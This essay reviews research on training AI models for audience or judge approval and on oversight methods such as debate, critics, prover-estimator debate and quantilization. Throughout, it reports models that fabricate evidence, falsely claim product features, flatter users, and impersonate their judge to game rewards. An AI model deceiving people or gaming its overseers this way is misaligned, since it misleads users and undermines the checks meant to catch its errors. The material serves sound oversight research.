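Wang's larger model learned to give more right answers when correctness was the reward, but it made no lasting progress under judges that accepted many wrong ones. Harm appeared where the judge couldn't tell right from wrong or where the model had little chance of succeeding honestly. The gap between approval and accuracy was largest where both were true.

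In the bridge case, the council should therefore find out what the program had to work with, as well as who sat on the panel. If nobody gave the program the bridge's measurements, it couldn't have calculated the loads, and training on the panel's scores could only have taught it to sound as though it had. The council can check this without knowing whether the report is right. It could also have the panel's members calculate the loads on a bridge whose strength engineers have already established, as Gozel did with the judge and the hidden tests, though such a test is seldom possible for moral arguments.

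## Experiments that trained models to persuade, sell or please

Advertisements, campaign speeches and friendly advice have no single correct version, but researchers can check the facts in them. They can train a model on an audience's responses, measure how much more often it wins approval, and separately count its false statements. In these experiments, approval means a purchase, a vote, a high rating or a change of opinion.

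### Two messages and twenty customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small language models write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story, and an audience of 20 people with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. The results below come from a version of the training in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

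The trained models then competed against their untrained originals, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. A third model compared each message with the product description, biography or article it was based on and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | Messages flagged before training | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
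| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, is the increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the fifth row. Disinformation fell in the last row. Some other headline figures combine results from different models. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from Qwen, which was trained by the other method. Populist rhetoric, such as attacks on "the radical progressive left", also rose by two or three percentage points from about a quarter of campaign statements.

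A simulated audience might like things that people don't. El and Zou tested this for Llama's sales pitches by asking people which of two descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), almost exactly the rate for the simulated audience. Nobody made the same check for elections or social media.

El and Zou didn't train a model on messages picked at random, which is a more serious gap. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1 per cent of the time, yet the share that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent. Greater approval can't explain the extra misrepresentations, since approval hardly rose. Some of the loss of accuracy may come from the training itself, whatever the audience prefers.

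### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) is the largest study of this kind. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in experiments with 19 language models. The models tried to change people's opinions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to them. Another model, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

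One method, best-of-n, used a reward model that the team had trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move somebody's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. With two open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. With models that companies had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5, the average gain in persuasion was only about 0.6 points, possibly because the candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

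When the team instead trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 points rather than falling, and persuasion didn't detectably change. Many of those earlier conversations came from GPT-4o, a stronger model than most of the others, so the Llama models may have become more accurate simply by imitating it.

An instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence reduced accuracy more than selection did. It was the most persuasive of eight strategies that the team put in the models' instructions, moving opinions by 10.6 points on average, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But under this instruction only 62 per cent of claims by the newer version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. That loss, which involved no selection, is several times larger than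 the one from choosing among 12 replies.

So selection might lower accuracy only by favouring replies with more claims. Among the Llama models, it added 1.15 claims per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the eight strategies, each additional claim went with 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. This rate comes from varying the instructions and may not apply to selection, but if it roughly does, the reward model was mostly choosing replies for something other than the number of claims.

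The false claims may not have made the AI more persuasive. When the team told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and it became, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the team allowed for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence that inaccuracy is a by-product of making many claims, though an instruction that raised inaccuracy by only 2.5 points is a weak test. False claims mislead the person in the conversation just as much if they are a by-product. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, the AI made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, or more than six false claims. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16 per cent, or about one,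 were inaccurate.

### Persuading with accurate facts

If facts persuade people, an honest persuader should also do well. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had a GPT-4 model talk to people about a conspiracy theory they believed. On average, their belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. When they told it to inform people rather than persuade them, belief fell by 11.6 points, so this instruction did not make the model less persuasive.

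Some participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief still fell by 9.1 points. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so the warning may have had a modest effect that went undetected. A larger effect would have been unfortunate here, because it would have led people to discount good evidence.

These conversations show that persuasive outputs can be accurate. But nobody had selected the replies for their persuasiveness, and the AI was arguing against theories that are mostly false, which gave it an advantage. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a model argue either for or against it, with permission to lie.

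In the first experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. About 27 per cent of the checkable claims for the theories were plainly false, compared with 12 per cent of those against. Participants nevertheless rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8. Large changes in belief were more common on the side of the truth, with 16 per cent of people who heard the case against a theory moving by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one.

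The researchers then told a standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Its arguments against the theories lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, down from 11.9 without the instruction. The arguments against the theories became clearly more persuasive than the arguments for them only after the researchers added this restriction. Accurate arguments can therefore be very persuasive, but the audience's reaction was a poor way to tell them from inaccurate ones.

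### A shop assistant that learned to say yes

A false answer to a customer's only question can win a sale, while an invented detail in an advertisement may win few extra customers. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated shop in which the customer wants a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, but can see only the prices, while the assistant has a table of features. The assistants were two small models from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which had used RLHF to make customers more satisfied at the end of the conversation. The "human" feedback came from a larger language model playing the customer.

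To measure indifference to truth in Frankfurt's sense, *Machine Bullshit* defines a Bullshit Index,

$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to a statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question, *y* is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false, and *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. The index is close to 0 both for an honest model, which asserts what it believes (*r* close to 1), and for a consistent liar, which asserts what it disbelieves (*r* close to −1). It approaches 1 when a model's claims are unrelated to its beliefs.

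RLHF raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped reporting what it knew about the products more than it had become confused about them. However, a model can also score as more indifferent just because it calls more statements true. The correlation behind the index contains a factor of √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of statements that the model calls true. If *q* rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the correlation falls by 40 per cent, even if the gap between the model's average belief in the statements it calls true and in those it calls false stays the same.

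The assistant's answers are easier to interpret. For the newer of the two models, Llama-3-8B, they changed as follows:

| What the table showed | Assistant claimed the feature before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three situations were equally common in the test, so the table supported a third of the possible claims. Before RLHF, when the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, the chance that the table supported it was

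$$\frac{87.5}{87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8} \approx 0.73$$

Afterwards it was 97.8/(97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9), or about 0.39. The assistant's "yes" went from being good evidence to being almost no evidence, while the share of replies that got the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 per cent.

*RLHS* includes a test with 200 people. Half dealt with an assistant trained on satisfaction at the end of the conversation, and half with one trained on ratings that a simulated customer gave after finding out more about the purchase. People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. The researchers then scored each decision: up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on the price, 0 for buying nothing and −1 for a product without the required feature. Customers of the first assistant averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing, and customers of the second averaged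 0.43.

The size of these effects may not be typical. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current models, and the shop gave customers no way to check an answer before buying. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, RLHF increased four kinds of empty, evasive or unsupported language by only about 8 to 10 per cent each. Those figures depend on a model's labels, and people who tried the same labelling agreed with one another little more than they would have by chance. The shop assistant's false claims are firmer evidence because the table shows whether it had grounds for them.

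### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. A small model made three speeches for the prosecution, and a larger one, acting as the juror, gave a probability of conviction after each. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability.

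When the juror began at 10 per cent, the untrained Qwen3-4B raised the probability by 49 percentage points. After 100 steps of training, it raised it by 86, close to the maximum of 90, and its fabrications had increased from about one per trial to more than six. A model twice the size improved from 37 points to 86 and also fabricated much more. Honest tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger rises, but the reward didn't depend on whether the tactics were honest.

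One result goes against the prediction that training moves errors into the judge's blind spots. At several stages of training, Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true according to the evidence list. At any given stage, the models recognised claims invented late in training as false more easily than claims invented before training. The reward may explain this, since an invention had to convince only the juror and earned nothing extra for being hard to detect by checking the list. When the model that played the juror also audited the speeches, it could pick out inventions that had helped to win the case.

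The trained prosecutors were also worse at recognising inventions, including their own, so some of their inventions were probably mistakes rather than lies. Telling the model which tactics to avoid had little lasting effect once training began. A penalty for each dishonest tactic cut the use of such tactics by more than half, but also removed much of the gain in persuasion.

### An update that users liked

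OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. An update it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the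 company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The trial users were a poor check because the training had just rewarded their kind of approval. The expert testers came closer to a check independent of the training, and they noticed something that did not show up in the ratings. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for how far approval rose or accuracy fell, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The account, which is the company's own, is good evidence that favourable ratings can accompany a worse product, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

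### What the audience could have noticed

The experiments that trained models on an audience's response, or selected their replies for it, usually raised approval but lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell in five of the six rows of El and Zou's table, in the open models that sent the most persuasive of 12 replies, in both shop assistants and in both prosecutors. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts and the models that imitated persuasive conversations. The losses ranged from about a third of a percentage point in Llama's sales pitches to 64 points in the shop when the assistant had no information about the feature.

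Part of this range may come from differences in the strength of selection. By the formula for best-of-n, choosing the better of two messages gives a divergence of about 0.2, and choosing the best of 12 gives about 1.6 for each reply. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning can produce a much larger divergence. But the tasks also differed, and a false answer about the one feature a customer needs brings a larger reward than a false detail in a pitch.

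In nearly every case, someone with the right record could have found the errors by reading the output. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78. Neither sentence looks wrong by itself, and the audience didn't have the description or the article. In the shop, customers heard the same "yes" before and after RLHF, although the feature table supported it 73 per cent of the time before and only 39 per cent after. Checking whether each sentence is true isn't always enough, because RLHF also made the assistants more likely to mislead customers with literally true statements, and such statements harmed customers more than they had before RLHF.

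## Ways of selecting that may keep approval close to truth

In the simulated shop, nobody had a reason to tell the customer that the assistant's "yes" was false. A rival seller with the same table of features would have had a reason, and the assistant might then have learned that false claims lose sales, even if it was still rewarded for the customer's approval. The damage in these experiments may therefore come partly from the lack of an opponent and partly from how hard the training pushed for approval. If so, a developer could keep approval as the target but add an opponent and push less hard.

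### An opponent who gains by exposing errors

In what AI researchers call *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In *consultancy*, one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is effectively in a consultancy, and this includes a council that reads only the favourite.

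The best-known comparison of debate and consultancy used models that are long out of date. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges to choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but the models arguing before them could, and software marked every quotation that matched the text. In consultancy, one model argued alone, and half the time it had to defend the wrong answer.

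| Judge | Correct without help | With consultancy | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The team also varied how strongly it selected arguments for persuasiveness. The models wrote up to 32 versions of an argument, and another model, which hadn't read the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The judge, also a model, became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. It became less accurate as consultants did, because selection helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one.

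The target was the judge's approval in both cases. A consultant loses nothing when the judge overlooks an error, but a debater has an opponent who gains by pointing it out. In the example of the thousand drafts, 200 drafts contained subtle errors after training, and the reviewer accepted 180 of them. Suppose a rival program now reads every draft, finds 80 per cent of the subtle errors and shows them to the reviewer, who rejects those drafts. The reviewer then accepts only 36 wrong drafts, and the share of accepted drafts that are wrong falls from 18.4 to 4.3 per cent. The original program also has more incentive to correct subtle errors, because correcting one now raises a draft's chance of acceptance by 82 percentage points instead of 10.

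This calculation assumes that the rival can find most of the errors, that the reviewer can recognise them once the rival points them out, and that the rival never talks the reviewer out of a correct draft. The first two assumptions fit the stories well, because a debater with the right answer could usually quote a supporting passage. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, judges became less accurate.

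A gullible judge may also partly explain the consultancy result. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a researcher who worked on a follow-up, the judge in the consultancies believed the model about 90 per cent of the time. The follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debaters instead of just picking their best arguments. Judges still became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

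Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on all of them. But consultancy is easy to beat if the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who answers alone is a more demanding comparison. Judges clearly did better with debate than alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks debate helped little or not at all, and giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it. A council that can get the bridge's measurements should therefore read them, or have an engineer read them, before it listens to two programs argue about them.

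The same study let the models choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. Judges then believed a lone consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When there was an opponent, judges rejected wrong answers much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often. Selecting the most persuasive of four arguments made debaters more persuasive without making judges significantly more accurate. The rise in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found may therefore depend on the judge needing information that only the debaters have.

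### Training against a critic

The more recent *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain when an opponent is useful. A model solved programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic that was free to agree or disagree commented on each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, lowering the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points without causing the judge to reject many more correct solutions.

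In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also did less checking after receiving criticism, and summarised the criticism instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the finding fits the earlier evidence on second opinions. They also found that one round of criticism worked as well as several.

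These judges assessed solutions that nobody had optimized to win their approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test by training a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model being trained also learned to act as a critic, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

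Without a critic, the solver's reward rose, but its accuracy improved early and then declined. It learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but did not later decline. It peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model rewarded for correct answers. Avoiding the decline matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

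Comparison alone didn't have this effect. When the judge picked the better of two solutions from the same model, the solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Training rewarded each solution for winning the judge's approval, but not for exposing a fault in the other.

But the critic is also rewarded for approval, so it too can learn to fool the judge. In early trials, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting objections to 150 words, but the limit also stopped critics from fully explaining subtle errors. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because it was rewarded more for attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question.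 Letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge, unless developers restrict what the critic can do.

People may benefit from debate more reliably than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41 per cent of the time before a debate and 58 per cent after it. When models acted as judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

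The opponent may not need to be hostile. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check, and reports that this improved judges' accuracy by 12.9 per cent on average. Judges seem to do better because somebody who understands the subject directs them to a point they can settle. It is unclear how well this will work as models improve. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other contests between a stronger model and a weaker overseer. Debate gave the overseer the best chance for a given gap in ability, but the overseer's chances fell in all four contests as the stronger model improved.

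### Flaws that neither side can find

An opponent can also help with arguments that are too long for the judge to read. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check. A dispute over whether a bridge is safe might narrow to the north pier, then to the concrete in the pier, and finally to a single drilled sample, which is all the judge has to examine.

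This works if the opponent knows where the flaw is. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, both sides know that an argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it with a reasonable amount of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater claims the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. The opponent can quickly show with a randomised test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

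Suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false. An opponent who has to guess will dispute the false one only one time in ten. If the debater keeps dividing the disputed range into ten, the chance that it still contains the factor after three rounds is one in a thousand. Otherwise, the debate ends at a range with no factor in it, and the judge sides with the liar. The judge could run the randomised test too here, but there is seldom such a test for arguments about bridges or research plans. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, arguments like this also arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

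Their solution changes the opponent's job. A *prover* still breaks the claim into smaller ones, but an *estimator* now gives each of them a probability instead of choosing one to dispute. The prover then picks a claim and asserts that its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward proportional to the error, and if it is wrong, it loses the same amount. The chosen claim is then broken down in the same way, and a person judges the last one.

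In the example of the large number, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover can't identify the false claim and will usually pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another round of splitting, it is off by about one point. The dishonest prover gains almost nothing, even though the estimator never found the factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit any dishonest prover's gains in this way, on average, without vastly more computation than the prover uses.

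An honest prover can count on winning only under two conditions. The model has to be able to answer correctly every smaller claim that comes up, and the argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the smaller claims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, an argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong,

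$$P(\text{conclusion is wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be flawed to remove that majority, so *ρ* is 4. In an argument with 100 essential steps, *ρ* is 100, because a 1 per cent doubt about each step could mean that one of them is certain to be wrong.

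The theorem guarantees the honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, that is 1/256 for an argument as stable as the one about the drug, but 1/100,000,000 if *ρ* is 100. Training could hardly detect an advantage that small. The method therefore favours conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence and may reject a long, delicate argument even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer mistake, and that seems right when the smaller claims depend on uncertain human judgement.

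The theorem describes what players would do if they responded almost perfectly to each other, and ordinary training may not produce such players. The paper's first published version had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects with a new definition of stability.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that splitting up a research question about an AI's safety may leave smaller questions on which experts still disagree, such as how relevant an experiment is. The answers then have to be combined, and their errors may be related. Ten papers that each suggest an AI is safe are weak evidence if all ten share the same mistaken assumption. In the prover-estimator method, the estimator can allow for claims that are likely to fail together, but only for a handful of claims at a time, because the bound on its work grows about eightfold with each extra claim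 at a given level.

### Choosing less hard

A council without a capable critic could still require less approval. Armstrong suggested that people decide in advance what would count as an acceptable world, then pick one at random instead of the one they like best. He expected siren and marketing worlds to be rare among the worlds that people would merely call pretty good. One of his readers suggested looking through worlds and taking the first acceptable one, which Armstrong thought was even better. If the worlds come up in random order, both methods give every acceptable world the same chance, but taking the first one avoids having to find the others.

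He also suggested restricting what people search through. The thousand random worlds that he considered safe to search would probably include no good one, and he guessed that a useful search would need at least a trillion. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions would instead give about 33.5 million possible futures, and some of these are likely to be good because people would have chosen the decisions for their importance. This works only if none of the options is the product of a search for approval. If one decision is whether to switch on an AI that maximises people's ratings, the list will include futures optimised for approval, which the restriction was meant to exclude.

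Jessica Taylor, a researcher in AI alignment, gave the idea a mathematical guarantee in 2016. In *quantilization*, people start with a distribution of outputs that they trust, such as drafts by a program that imitates qualified engineers. They rank the outputs by approval and draw one at random from the top fraction *q*. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the others become impossible. If *p*(*x*) is the original probability of output *x*, and *c*(*x*) is any cost that is never negative, the expected cost is

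$$\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } q} \frac{p(x)}{q}\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{\text{all } x} p(x)\,c(x)$$

The sum on the right is the expected cost of a random draw, so quantilization can multiply that cost by at most 1/*q*. This bound holds for every kind of cost, including ones nobody has thought of, no matter how badly the judge errs.

Suppose one draft in 10,000 overlooks a dangerous crack but reads so well that the panel ranks it above all the others. Relying on that draft would cost the council £50 million. Suppose also that the panel ranks the remaining drafts correctly and that their quality is normally distributed.

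| Drawn at random from | Chance of the dangerous report | Expected loss | Average quality otherwise (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 0.01% | £5,000 | 0 |
| Top tenth | 0.1% | £50,000 | 1.8 |
| Top hundredth | 1% | £500,000 | 2.7 |
| Top thousandth | 10% | £5 million | 3.4 |
| Top ten-thousandth | 100% | £50 million | – |

Each step down the table multiplies the expected loss by ten, while the gain in quality gets smaller. This is the worst case that the guarantee allows, because the dangerous drafts are the ones the panel likes most. The council can use the guarantee without knowing that the crack exists, as long as it believes that a random draft would rarely do much harm. It then has to decide how much extra risk a better report is worth.

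Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, since it makes any output at most *n* times as likely as before. This is why the one-in-a-million exploit did almost no damage when the judge chose from a hundred drafts. A developer who already uses best-of-n with a small *n* therefore has much of the protection that quantilization offers. Training usually has no such limit and can turn an extremely rare output into the usual one.

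The strength of the guarantee depends on how common errors are in the original distribution. In the example of the thousand drafts, 2 per cent contained subtle errors even before training. Drawing from the top hundredth could multiply that share by up to 100, so every draft in that group could contain such an error without violating the guarantee. If the program had already been trained on the panel's approval, a fifth of its drafts would contain such errors, and even a random draw would be risky. Quantilization protects against harms that are rare in ordinary outputs and that selection would make common, but it can't remove errors that are already common.

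One of Armstrong's readers made the more basic objection that a narrower search doesn't in itself change the share of good worlds. If you divide the acceptable worlds into small groups at random, each group will on average contain the same share of good ones as the whole. Armstrong answered that the share doesn't matter when people pick the top-ranked world, because one siren is enough to win. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. Among 10^102 random worlds, about a hundred will be acceptable, and the chance that any is a siren or marketing world is about one in 10^18.

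That is a good defence of small searches, but it doesn't support his first remedy. If people choose at random among acceptable worlds, the chance of a bad one is the share of acceptable worlds that are bad, however many worlds they search. Whether this is safer than taking the favourite depends on the judge. When the judge's errors were heavy-tailed, as in the earlier example, the top tenth of outputs were better on average than the top thousandth. When the errors were small and normally distributed, average quality kept rising as selection became stricter, and a cautious council would have given up much of that gain without any benefit.

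### The same panel, used differently

Someone who knows only that people selected an output for approval therefore doesn't know how suspicious to be. The target matters, because a judge who rewards what looks right creates an opportunity for error. But the method of selection also matters. Khan and colleagues got opposite results from the same target by adding an opponent, and in the quantilization example the same panel was either nearly harmless or certain to choose disaster, depending on how strongly the council relied on its ranking.

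Opposition and restraint also make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A critic can catch common errors, which quantilization can't remove, and restraint limits how often a rare flaw that the critic misses can reach the council. A judge who answers before seeing what the program wrote gives some protection against a critic and a solver who are both persuasive but wrong. None of these checks helps much if nobody involved can recognise a mistake.

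Suppose the panel had chosen among ten drafts instead of several thousand, and nobody had trained the program that wrote them to please the panel. Suppose also that a rival program, given the bridge's measurements and rewarded for every error it could demonstrate, found none in the report the panel liked best. The panel would still have picked that report because they liked it, but the councillor would have much less reason to distrust it.
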